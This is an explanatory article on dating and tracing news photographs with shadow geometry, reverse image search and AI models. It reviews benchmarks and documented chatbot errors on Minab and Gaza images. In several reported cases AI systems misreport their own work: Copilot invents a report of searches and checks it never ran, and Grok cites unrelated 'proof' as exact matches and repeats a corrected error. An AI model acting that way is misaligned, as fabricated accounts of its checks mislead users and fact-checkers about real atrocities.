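
A 2 m pole with a 2 m shadow gives tan h = 1, so the sun is at 45°. At local noon, when the sun is highest, its elevation depends on the latitude and on the declination, which is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. The declination swings between 23.4° south in December and 23.4° north in June. For a place north of the tropics,

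h = 90° − latitude + declination

At 52° north this becomes 45° = 38° + declination, so the declination is 7°. The sun has that declination twice a year, on about 8 April and 4 September. The trees in the photograph can show which date is right, since many at that latitude are still bare or in bud in early April and in full leaf in September.

Local noon, when the sun is highest, is rarely at 12:00 on the clock. In the Netherlands, at about 52° north, it falls at around 13:40 in April. If a church clock in a photograph shows 12:00 and someone takes that as local noon, they would calculate a date of 8 April from the sun's height. The correct spring date is about 22 April, because the sun was still climbing.

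A mistake about the place also changes the date. Here the true latitude is 52° and the shadow is the same:

- If the assumed latitude is 53°, about 111 km too far north, the date moves two or three days later.
- If it is 55°, the answer is 16 April instead of 8 April.
- If the investigator knows only that the country is Germany, any date from about 27 March to 16 April fits, as do about three weeks in late summer.

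The method is much weaker near the solstices because the declination hardly changes from day to day. An error of 1° around 21 June can move the date by 17 days. Measuring the shadow also introduces error, because a camera foreshortens anything that points towards or away from it. If the 2 m shadow looks 2.2 m long, the April date comes out a week too early.

Away from noon, the investigator also needs the sun's direction A, measured clockwise from north. With δ as the declination and φ as the latitude,

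sin δ = sin φ · sin h + cos φ · cos h · cos A

The shadow points directly away from the sun, but a photograph shows only its angle relative to the camera, so the investigator has to work out which way the camera faced. Near noon, a 15° error in the camera's direction shifts the estimated time by about 43 minutes but the date by only two days. Later in the day, it shifts the date much more. If the same pole has a 3.5 m shadow and the sun is 60° west of south, the formula again gives about 8 April, but a 15° error changes that to 23 March or 30 April, depending on which way the error goes.

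Bellingcat's ShadowFinder, a free tool, uses the same geometry to find a place when the time is known. The user enters an object's height, the length of its shadow, and the date and time, and the tool marks everywhere on a world map that the shadow would have that length. These places form a ring around the point where the sun is overhead. For the 2 m pole at 13:40 Dutch time on 8 April, that point is in south-western Nigeria. The ring's radius is 90° − h, which here is 45°, or about 5,000 km along the Earth's surface. The ring runs through the Netherlands, northern Iraq and north-eastern Brazil, so the user needs other clues to identify the exact location. A one-hour error in the time shifts the ring by 15° of longitude, or up to 1,670 km.

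Someone who already knows the place can use SunCalc instead and try different dates until the sun's position fits the picture. Either way, the tool does the arithmetic reliably, but the result is only as accurate as the measurements and the place or time the user supplies.

### TimeSpot

A model could in principle learn to read shadows and signs of the season directly. TimeSpot, a benchmark that Wasi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measures how well models from 2024 and 2025 do this. The researchers chose 1,455 photographs with few landmarks and little text. For each one, the model fills in nine fields: season, month, local time, phase of daylight, continent, country, climate zone, type of surroundings and coordinates. The correct answers come from each photograph's timestamp and coordinates, which annotators checked against the picture. There is no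 field for the year or the day of the month, so even a perfect set of answers would not give a full date.

| Field | Best model | Score | Average of three human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking | 77.59% | 67.89% |
| Season | o4-mini | 65.81% | 86.56% |
| Month | o4-mini | 48.20% | 46.06% |
| Phase of daylight | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.09% | 92.22% |
| Time, within one hour | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 33.74% | 57.89% |

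A model's skill at identifying where a photograph was taken is poor evidence of its skill at identifying when. The model that was best at naming the country got the time right for only 22.19% of the photographs. A small open model was best at identifying the time, ahead of every OpenAI and Google model tested.

In Wasi and colleagues' results, o4-mini was slightly better than the experts at naming the month, although the paper concludes that models lag behind experts on every question about time. The human figures may also be unreliable, because one table's caption calls them "projected" and some are impossible if each person answered all 1,455 photographs. For example, one student's score of 46.28% for identifying countries falls between the scores for 673 correct answers (46.25%) and 674 (46.32%).

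Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking's 892.54 km distance error is a mean, not a median, according to the formula in the paper's appendix. GPT-5-mini's mean was 1,390 km even though only 17% of its answers were more than 1,000 km off, so a few very bad guesses must account for much of it. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking was off by 3.04° of latitude on average, enough to move the date worked out from the pole by about eight days.

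The errors in the hour are large. The lowest mean error of any model was 3 hours 36 minutes. If the 1,182 daytime photographs were spread evenly between 08:00 and 18:00 and the 273 night ones were taken at around 21:00, answering 14:00 every time would give a slightly lower mean error, about three and a half hours. The real times are surely less evenly spread, and that fixed answer would be within an hour only about 16% of the time, so the models do get some information about the hour from the pictures, but not much.

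The ability to tell the hour also doesn't seem to come from reading shadows. Wasi and colleagues list the sun or shadows as the main clue to the time for 573 of the photographs. GPT-5-mini was within an hour on 22.8% of these, compared with 21.55% of the whole set. For pictures with snow or ice, it got the season right 69.4% of the time but the hour right only 18.3% of the time.

Instead, the models favour habitual times. Their answers cluster around 09:00, 12:00 and 18:00, and for night scenes they tend to give a common evening time such as 20:30. Wasi and colleagues found this in every family of models they tested and with different prompts. An answer of 18:00 is best read as "the light looks like evening". An answer that looks more precise, such as 20:30, deserves no more trust. The models were overconfident about these finer questions too.

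The worst errors come from confusing sunrise with sunset, which makes the estimated time wrong by 10 to 12 hours. The colours are much the same, so the model would need to know whether the camera faced east or west. In one example, a model placed a scene from Uruguay in neighbouring Argentina, a small mistake, but got the time wrong by about 11 hours. City streets also cause errors, because tall buildings hide the low sun and cut off shadows. A model judged a morning street scene in Turkey to be from the afternoon, four hours late. Estimates can be very accurate in open country with a clear view of the sun. For a desert sunset, the model was off by nine minutes and 3.5 km.

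### Answers that contradict each other

The fields in TimeSpot depend on one another. July is winter in Argentina and summer in Germany, so the answer "Germany, July, winter" must contain at least one mistake. A local time of 23:00 also contradicts "midday". Wasi and colleagues describe such contradictions as frequent and suggest that models fill in each field without checking it against the others.

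The paper's table is weaker evidence that models contradict themselves about season and month than it seems. It lists a mismatch between the two in 25.02% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 30.10% of those from InternVL3-78B, a large open model. But these figures almost exactly match the share of photographs for which each model got the season right and the month wrong. A model that answers "summer, July" for a photograph taken in August has made a small error but hasn't contradicted itself. Getting the month right and the season wrong usually is a contradiction, but this happened in less than 1% of answers for both models. The table doesn't count contradictions where both are wrong, so the true rate is unknown.

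TimeSpot is also a weak test of whether models account for the reversed seasons in the southern hemisphere, because only 137 of its photographs were taken there. A model that always assumed northern seasons would lose little accuracy.

The paper also reports that ten models all scored 0% on autumn, which can't be right. GPT-5-mini's correct answers for the other three seasons add up to about 45% of the photographs, but its overall season score was 58.43%, so it must have recognised about half of the autumn scenes. The scoring for the autumn result may have treated "fall" and "autumn" as different answers.

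Checking a model's answers against one another is still worthwhile because it takes seconds. A user can ask for the country, month, season and hour together and look for combinations that can't occur. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, a model may place a scene in the wrong hemisphere and change the month to match.

### Training a model on the task

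Wasi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Training it to estimate the time raised the share of its guesses that were within one hour of the correct time from 20.27% to 24.79%. Training it to identify the country raised its country accuracy from 14.20% to 19.24%. A model trained on both tasks improved less on each, reaching 22.36% for the time and 15.72% for the country.

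The paper's explanation is that the two tasks conflict. To recognise a country, a model should ignore how the light changes with the hour, but to tell the time it must use those changes. This is plausible and consistent with the smaller gains from joint training. The paper's other evidence is that training on one task worsened performance on the other, but the drops were only 0.28 and 0.49 percentage points, or a handful of photographs. The experiment used a small model and fewer than 600 training pictures, so it can't show what a large model would gain from millions of timestamped photographs.

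### Estimating the year

An earlier study, *Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023), tested how well OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, could tell the year of Dutch press photographs taken from 1950 to 1999, nearly all black and white. The study compared each picture with the phrase "a photograph from the year" followed by each year in turn, and took the best match. The answers were off by 15.8 years on average. If the photographs were spread evenly over the 50 years, guessing 1975 every time would have given an average error of only 12.5 years.

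OpenCLIP tended to guess too early, apparently because it associated black and white with age. When Barancová and colleagues coloured the pictures by computer, the mean error fell to 13.2 years. For one church photograph taken in 1999, the guess changed from 1952 to 1999. Training a simple classifier on OpenCLIP's features reduced the error more, to 6.65 years, and colouring the pictures then made almost no difference. People in an earlier study were off by 10.9 years, though on a different collection, which covered 1930 to 1999.

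The trained classifier also did better when a photograph contained people, cars or buses, and worse when it contained boats, trains or horses. Clothes, hairstyles and car designs change every few years, while horses look the same in any decade.

Dating an object is easier than dating the photograph that shows it. Tekaya and colleagues asked models when the object in a photograph first appeared. One of their best models was off by about 2.6 years for cars and mobile phones, but by about 33 years for musical instruments. Part of the gap comes from the range of possible answers, since the phones covered only four decades and the instruments nearly three centuries. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Putting "Was built in the year" before the year, instead of giving the year alone, cut one model's mean error from 48 years to 7.

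The year a building was constructed also gives only the earliest possible date for a photograph. If a model correctly dates a building to 1890, the photograph could have been taken that year or at any time since. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on the construction years of buildings, using 55,546 pictures from Wikipedia. Models were up to 34% more accurate on famous buildings than on ordinary ones, which suggests that they remembered the dates of famous buildings instead of judging the architecture.

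General models have since become much better at estimating the year. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the exact year of 1,028 colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025. It also showed them pairs of photographs and asked which was older, first with both in colour and then with one converted to greyscale. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

| | Exact year | Mean error | Pairs, both in colour | Pairs, older one grey | Pairs, newer one grey |
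|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.58% | 1.91 years | 86.25% | 88.17% | 78.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.48% | 2.16 years | 77.83% | 87.50% | 55.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.98% | 3.62 years | 77.00% | 86.33% | 56.83% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.43% | 12.43 years | 64.92% | 90.58% | 24.92% |

These models are also from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The models tested still tended to take black and white as a sign of age. When only the newer photograph was black and white, GPT-5.2 was barely better than chance, and the small InternVL model chose wrongly three times out of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected. Zhou and colleagues found the effect weakest for electronics, whose designs change quickly, and stronger for politics and sport.

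An investigator can run the same check on a single photograph by converting it to greyscale, or colouring it if it is already black and white, and asking the model for the year again. If the answer moves by decades, the model probably based its estimate on the colours rather than the contents.

Models can also date a photograph from the faces of people whose birth years are known. In *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*, Paplhám and Franc (2025) identify the people in a picture, estimate how old each one looks and add that age to their year of birth. If a woman born in 1940 looks 35, the photograph is from about 1975. If the man beside her was born in 1952 and looks 26, his age suggests 1978. Because age estimates are rough, the method uses each person's apparent age to assign a probability to each possible year, then multiplies the probabilities across people to favour the years that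 fit everyone. It can also consider when each person was active in public life.

Paplhám and Franc tested this on more than a million film and television stills and compared it with a model they had trained to date a picture from the whole scene. The scene model was more accurate when the picture contained one known face, and the face method was more accurate when there were two or more. The scene model may also have been using faces. It was off by 3.25 years on stills with at least one identified person and 5.35 years on stills with none, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to recognise frequent actors. The dates they tested against are approximate, because they used the year of release and filming usually comes earlier.

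The face method suits a family album or a film archive, where names and birth years are on record. It doesn't help with a crowd of strangers, and for most news pictures, an investigator who can identify the people will have quicker ways to find the date.

### Recognising the event

Identifying the event in a photograph usually dates it more precisely than any physical clue. A shirt design or a stadium roof may narrow a football picture to a few years, and a shadow may narrow it to two possible days in each of those years. But someone who recognises the 2014 World Cup final can look up the day, 13 July, and the kick-off time. The picture only needs enough detail to identify the event, because the date and time come from written records.

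This probably explains much of the success in *Seeing Time*. Zhou and colleagues chose many photographs of World Cups, summits, disasters and product launches. They removed any with a visible year, such as a "Beijing 2008" banner, and general city views that could belong to several decades, such as a hillside favela that had looked much the same since the late twentieth century. Excluding those views was reasonable for a test with one correct answer per picture, but many of the photographs investigators have to date are like them. The 55.58% is therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the year of a photograph of an ordinary street.

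Photographs of recurring events are harder to date. A model that recognises an Olympic opening ceremony still has to find a detail that belongs to only one year, such as the stadium or a team's uniform.

The method fails completely on a new event unless the model can search the web, because the best match in its training data is something older. This is one reason chatbots misdate news photographs. New objects cause a similar problem. *Seeing Time* includes pictures of the iPhone 17, which went on sale in September 2025, months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that has never seen the phone will tend to mistake it for an earlier one and date the photograph to an earlier year.

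A measured shadow at a known place can show that a photograph's claimed hour is wrong, even when the event happened yesterday and isn't in the model's training data.

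## Finding the original source of a news photograph

When a news agency publishes a photograph, the caption usually gives the place, the date and the photographer's name. Anyone who finds the caption doesn't have to work out the place and date from shadows or street signs. The photographer's name is almost never visible in the picture, so a model that has neither found nor memorized a published copy can only guess it.

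### Matching a picture and searching for its description

According to Columbia Journalism Review, search engines such as TinEye and Google Images turn an image's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint in their databases. A very simple fingerprint shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour on the right, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. A copy saved at a different size gives nearly the same 64, while an unrelated photograph matches about half of them by chance. Commercial engines use more elaborate methods, partly because this one fails on cropped copies.

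Most of the chatbots that the magazine's Tow Center tested in 2025 instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words and refined the query. A description leaves out most of what makes a photograph unique, which is why one chatbot mistook a wrecked kitchen in Morocco for one in Ukraine. Adding detail is of limited help because the engine compares the query with the text on web pages, and people who caption news photographs write down the town and the event rather than details such as the colour of the kitchen cupboards.

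*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a written description leaves out. The researchers tried to work out where *New York Times* photographs came from by finding related news articles. In one method, a small open model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, wrote a caption for each photograph, and a program looked for articles with similar captions. The top result gave the right location 11.4% of the time, compared with 32.5% when the researchers asked the same model for the location directly. Most of the search errors came from captions too generic to match a particular article, so the model could get more information from the pictures than it put in its captions.

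For video, searching by text can work better than reverse image search. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for video misinformation, compared how often the two methods found a video's original source. It submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and collected the top ten results for each frame. Lens found the source of 26% of the videos, whereas models that searched repeatedly by text found up to 60%. Search engines index a video's thumbnail but seldom the frames inside it, while its title often names the people, place or event shown. A text search therefore has a fair chance of finding the source if the model recognises a person, place or event in the video.

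Search products have also started to mix exact matching with scene identification. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) reports from tests in Australia that Google Lens now opens on a general tab, with exact matches, visual matches and AI Mode under separate tabs. He found that exact matching still works, but the tools increasingly try to identify the scene before checking whether the same image appears elsewhere. Someone who stops at the first tab may be looking at pictures of similar places.

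### Fourteen correct answers out of 280

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It gave them ten authentic news photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each one was real, where and when it was taken, and who its source was. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. The chatbots succeeded on 14 of 280 queries (5%).

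Columbia Journalism Review notes that a fact-checker could have found the answers reasonably quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. The chatbots did best on location, worse on the date and worst on the photographer, which makes sense because they mostly worked from visible clues. A mistake about the location often led to mistakes about the date and photographer too.

GPT-5 did much better than the 5% average, answering just over a quarter of its queries correctly. If the 280 queries were split equally among the seven chatbots, GPT-5 got about 11 of its 40 right, and the other six together got about three right in 240 attempts. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, and gave the addresses of pages that carried the photograph. It did so inconsistently, though, and because the test used only ten photographs, its correct answers could come from just three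 or four pictures that it found repeatedly.

Modes such as Deep Research, in which a chatbot spends more time on a question, produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

All these products are from 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on 2026 models. The 5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a current chatbot can do, especially since newer systems may have better tools. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), a test of models that browse the web, gives them reverse image search, text search, image search, cropping and page visits. With reverse image search, a model can look for a picture without describing it, but it still has to choose the tool and read the results correctly.

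### Authentic photographs judged fake

Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, although all were authentic. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did worst, calling six of them AI-generated, even though OpenAI promoted it for its visual reasoning and it had won Bellingcat's geolocation test that June. Chatbots also sometimes called a downloaded photograph fake and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse.

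The chatbots often gave the same reason, that the news media had never published the picture. GPT-5 gave it for a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, reporting that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy at a reputable outlet and arguing that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press. The inference was reasonable, but the press had published the photograph and the search had missed it.

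Reverse image search misses published pictures quite often. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) reports that it returned results for only about 70% of a set of already published news photographs. In the *NewsRECON* study, it returned no web page to use as evidence for 172 of 624 pictures (28%) from fact-checking articles.

When a search often misses authentic photographs, finding no earlier copy is weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are AI-generated and 900 are authentic and already published. If the search finds no earlier copy of the generated ones and misses 30% of the authentic ones, 100 generated and 270 authentic photographs have no match. A photograph without a match is then still 2.7 times as likely to be authentic as generated. If the search misses 95% of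 the authentic photographs, as a search by description might, 855 of them have no match, and the odds that an unmatched photograph is authentic are 855 to 100, close to the 900 to 100 before the search.

The inference is even weaker if the photograph is new or if the chatbot never searched. Copilot, for example, invented a report of searches and other checks.

Hunter's example shows how much the result depends on the search engine. When he searched for a photograph taken in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, Google Lens found no exact matches and suggested that the image might be unique or not yet widely shared. Google's AI Mode confidently gave the wrong place. Yandex, a Russian search engine, found the same file in three sizes on several websites. A careful researcher would therefore report the first result as "Google Lens found no copy on this date", not "this photograph has never been published".

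Published fact-checks can make reverse image search seem more successful than it is, because fact-checkers have little reason to write about searches that found nothing. When a fact-check mentions a reverse image search, the search was almost always successful, according to *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation that involves images and other media.

Deciding whether a picture is authentic requires other evidence. In July 2026 PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, examined a photograph released by Senator Mitch McConnell that some people suspected was AI-generated or old. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, and his team analysed the faces, lighting and shading and found no sign of AI generation. Verification tools from OpenAI and Google found no marker from either company's image generators. Social media users had posted what they said were answers from Grok and Google's AI search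 dating the photograph to 2023, but the posts did not link to any dated copy, so they gave no reason to believe the date.

Such markers have become easier to check. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in May 2026 that Google had extended checks for SynthID, its invisible watermark, to Lens and AI Mode as well as the Gemini app. A watermark is good evidence that software made or altered an image. Its absence is much weaker evidence of the opposite, because the image may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

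### Generated images judged real

Chatbots also mistake AI-generated images for real photographs. In a November 2025 report carried by RNZ (2025), the news agency AFP found that a supposed protest photograph had been made with Google's Gemini, yet both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called it genuine. The Tow Center could not have found this error because it used only authentic photographs.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a larger collection of such cases on 28 August 2026. For each fact-check since February, its reporters had written a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim, then put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models before and after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before their articles appeared and six after.

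These are not 39 wrong answers, because Full Fact listed most claims once even when several systems got them wrong. Counting how often each system appears among the 33 earlier errors gives this:

| System | Errors in which it appears (of 33) |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate error rates from these counts, but Grok's lead is still large enough to be notable.

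Six of the 33 errors were about text, such as a false claim about a council's statements, and 27 were about pictures or video. In 14 of those 27, at least one system misidentified a generated or edited image, usually by calling it real. In two more, ChatGPT mistook fiction for news footage, once from a video game and once from an Egyptian television series. In another ten, the systems gave the wrong place, date or event for real footage, including fires that they wrongly placed in Tel Aviv. In the remaining case, a system called real footage AI-generated. This mix mostly reflects the claims that Full Fact investigates, which tend to be false ones spreading online, so it doesn't show that chatbots mistake fakes for real pictures more often than the reverse.

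The answers often improved once Full Fact's fact-check was online. For example, every system that had been wrong about a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself. By then, however, the question largely tested whether the system could find and use the fact-check. Even so, five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the one new error, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

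OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their APIs, which are meant for software developers, instead of the apps most people use. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This seriously limits what the test shows about how well models read pictures, because a model that receives only a link may never see the image. It matters less for judging the answers people get, since many people paste in links too.

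Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. The result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the day a false picture began to spread.

One case from September 2026 involved the image itself and the public chatbots. After a White House state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September, an altered photograph appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked four chatbots about it:

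| Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|
| Grok | Real |
| ChatGPT | Fake |
| Gemini | Fake, because the fork and spoon looked warped and fused |
| Copilot | Not enough evidence either way |

Grok gave the same answer when Novak challenged it, on the grounds that the people, clothing and room all matched the documented event. Most of them did, because the picture was an edited version of a real photograph from the dinner. Getting the place and date right therefore did not show that Musk had held up his cutlery. Gemini gave a better reason, since it concerned the part that someone had changed, but real objects can look odd in a photograph too. The original, which Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images and which was widely available online, settled the matter. Comparing the two versions shows exactly what changed, which a list of suspicious details can't do.

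### Photographs used out of context

A false caption on an authentic photograph is a more common problem than one might think. More than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023 consisted of images out of context, according to figures from AMMeBa that Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, cite. Their system, COVE, first predicts the true context of an image and only then judges the caption. It works in six steps:

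1. It runs a reverse image search and collects the captions of matching pictures.
2. It looks for Wikipedia entries on people, landmarks and other things that may be in the picture.
3. A vision-language model describes the whole image, the people and the separate objects.
4. A language model uses this evidence to fill in seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It can answer "Unknown".
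5. If the date or location is missing, the system writes questions that might help and looks for answers in Wikipedia.
6. A model compares the caption with the completed context.

In some cases the captions from the first step already settle the verdict, and the system skips the last one.

The researchers tested COVE on two collections. NewsCLIPpings contains news photographs, half of them paired with another photograph's caption. 5Pils-OOC has 624 pictures from fact-checks, mostly from East Africa and South Asia, each with one accurate and one false caption. The date and location scores in the table run up to 100 and fall as the error grows, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

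| | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Date score | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Location score | 51.6 | 28.9 |
| Captions judged correctly, using COVE's context | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| Captions judged correctly, using the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| Captions judged correctly by the best rival system | 93.5% | 56.3% |

COVE scored 58.2% on the real cases, which beats its rivals but is a poor result, since guessing would score 50%. It tended to reject captions, catching 83% of the false ones but accepting only 33% of the accurate ones. When the researchers supplied the true context, the same language model was right almost every time. This was partly because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from that context, but the model also caught 92% of the false ones. Finding out what the picture shows is therefore harder than comparing it with the caption.

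COVE worked out a photograph's context mainly from other people's captions. Without the captions found by reverse image search, its location score on a sample of news photographs fell from about 55 to 15, and its date score from 48 to 10. The Wikipedia step caused errors on photographs from outside the West. In a sample of the errors on 5Pils-OOC, a third came from Wikipedia entries unrelated to the picture, compared with none on NewsCLIPpings.

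The case for establishing a photograph's context first is that people reuse the photograph with one false caption after another, and the same context can help check each of them. To test this, the researchers had six students judge 90 new captions for 30 images. Three of the students then saw the context COVE had predicted when it checked an older caption of each image, and the share they judged correctly by majority vote rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. The other three saw explanations from SNIFFER, a system that points out inconsistencies in a caption, and their share rose from 38.9% to 60.0%. Since 68 of the 90 captions were false, answering "false" every time would have scored 75.6%, so the rise from 34.4% overstates how much COVE helped. But the students who saw its context recognised every accurate caption as accurate, while answering "false" every time would have got all of those wrong.

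Google DeepMind has an experimental tool with a similar purpose. *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory* (Sud and Bregler, 2025) introduced it as a way to explore where an online image came from.

COVE needs a published copy of the photograph to work well. NewsRECON, a later system, is for pictures that reverse image search can't find. It compares the photograph with captions written for 88,859 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, and takes the place and date from the articles that fit best. On the 172 fact-checked pictures without search results, Qwen2.5VL-7B using NewsRECON's articles beat COVE by more than eight points on a combined score for date and place. COVE still scored higher on the full set of 624 pictures.

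Dates remained much harder to identify than places. With the articles, Qwen2.5VL-7B named the exact location of 35.5% of the *New York Times* photographs but the exact date of only 4.8%. *M4FC* (2025), a newer multilingual collection of fact-checked images, also reports that dates are harder, with a best score of 30.3 for the date and 45.0 for the location. These two scores are only loosely comparable, because the date score depends on the error in years and the location score on the error in thousands of kilometres.

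Related articles can also mislead a model. In a sample of 50 photographs, they led the model to correct the location in five cases and to abandon a correct answer in six. Over the full test set, the share of photographs located exactly rose by only three percentage points. An article about a similar event in another town can look like good evidence, and the model has no published copy of the photograph to check it against.

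## Errors from resemblance to earlier images

Even without a misleading article, a model may mistake a new photograph for one of an older, widely published event that looks much the same, and give that event's place and date. This resemblance error differs from confusing neighbouring countries because the wrong answer is a particular event, which may have happened on another continent.

Mistaking a new photograph for an earlier one can do more harm than most location errors. If a model assigns a photograph from a current war to an attack ten years ago, the error wrongly implies that whoever posted the picture passed off an old image as new.

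### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed 160 children and five staff. On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves.

Users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, about the picture. According to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026), Grok told some users that the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave others a different explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026) reports that Gemini also got it wrong, and that the two chatbots attributed the picture to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Gemini presumably answered Turkey, since Grok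 had answered Jakarta. The press had photographed mass burials in both countries, in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake and in Indonesia during the 2021 Covid wave.

Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, traced the photograph by reverse image search to Araghchi's post and to a Reuters page of 2 March with a caption that named Minab. Reuters had credited the picture to Iranian sources, so the caption was not independent proof. Alt News therefore compared another photograph of the burial site with Google Maps and found that it matched the cemetery in Minab. Reuters also analysed satellite data and detected major disturbance at the town cemetery in the days after the strike, in an investigation carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The map match establishes the place, but an old photograph of the same cemetery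 would also have matched, so the satellite data are needed to support the date.

People made the same mistake as Grok. On 3 March a lawyer in India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, posted that the picture showed Indonesia during Covid, and his post had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News wrote about it. It is unclear whether Grok's answer came from posts like his, his claim came from Grok, or the two errors were independent. Other accounts called the photograph AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) argues that such doubt left the victims having to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

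Grok also misplaced video of the bombed school in Minab. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) found that within about a day Grok identified the clip as the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, then as the 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul, and finally as Minab. The Peshawar answer came in response to a neutral question that asked only for the time and location. When users asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News report that showed nothing like the clip, then listed the crowds, the smoke and a silver car as exact matches. Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, had already matched the building to coordinates in Minab on the day of the strike.

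The German broadcaster DW found that footage from Peshawar looks entirely different. If so, the two videos were similar mainly in that both could be described as an attack on a school with many dead children. Resemblance errors may therefore come from similar descriptions as well as similar-looking pictures.

### Four photographs from Gaza

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture in Gaza City of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. *Grok, is that Gaza?*, by AFP reporters Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), reports that Grok identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old photographed in Yemen in October 2018. Users shared the answer widely and accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but the next day it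 answered "Yemen" again.

The model repeats the error because its parameters don't change when a user corrects it. The correction becomes part of that conversation only, so the next user gets the same model as the first did. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, makes much the same point in AFP's report. A chatbot's apology therefore doesn't show that it will give the next person the right answer.

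AFP also showed the photograph to Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. It too answered Yemen, even though Mistral trains its models partly on AFP's articles. The matching answer suggests that the error was not unique to Grok, but Le Chat may have searched the web and found Grok's answer, which had spread widely on social media by then.

Grok misplaced three other photographs from Gaza at about the same time:

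| Photograph | Actual place and date | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam Dawwas (AFP) | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 | Yemen, October 2018 |
| Another starving child (AFP) | Gaza, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two (Associated Press) | Shati refugee camp, 23 July 2025 | Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 |
| A girl begging for food (Associated Press) | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | Northern Iraq, August 2014 |

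DW's *Fact check* (2025) confirmed the two Associated Press pictures through the agency's records, which include other frames from the same scene at a community kitchen. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, also looked for the older photograph that Grok had supposedly recognised. Grok had credited it to Rodi Said of Reuters and described the subject as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group. Said photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features, and a colleague photographed another girl who looked vaguely similar, but neither picture was the one from Gaza.

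Grok also gave different dates, 10 August 2014 in one answer and 11 August in another. If it had found an earlier copy, it should have been able to give a single date and a link, so the lack of either was a warning sign. A claim that a photograph is old is unusually easy to test, because the older copy must exist somewhere.

### The Glasgow fire and the Moroccan kitchen

These two cases look similar to the others, but what went wrong was probably different.

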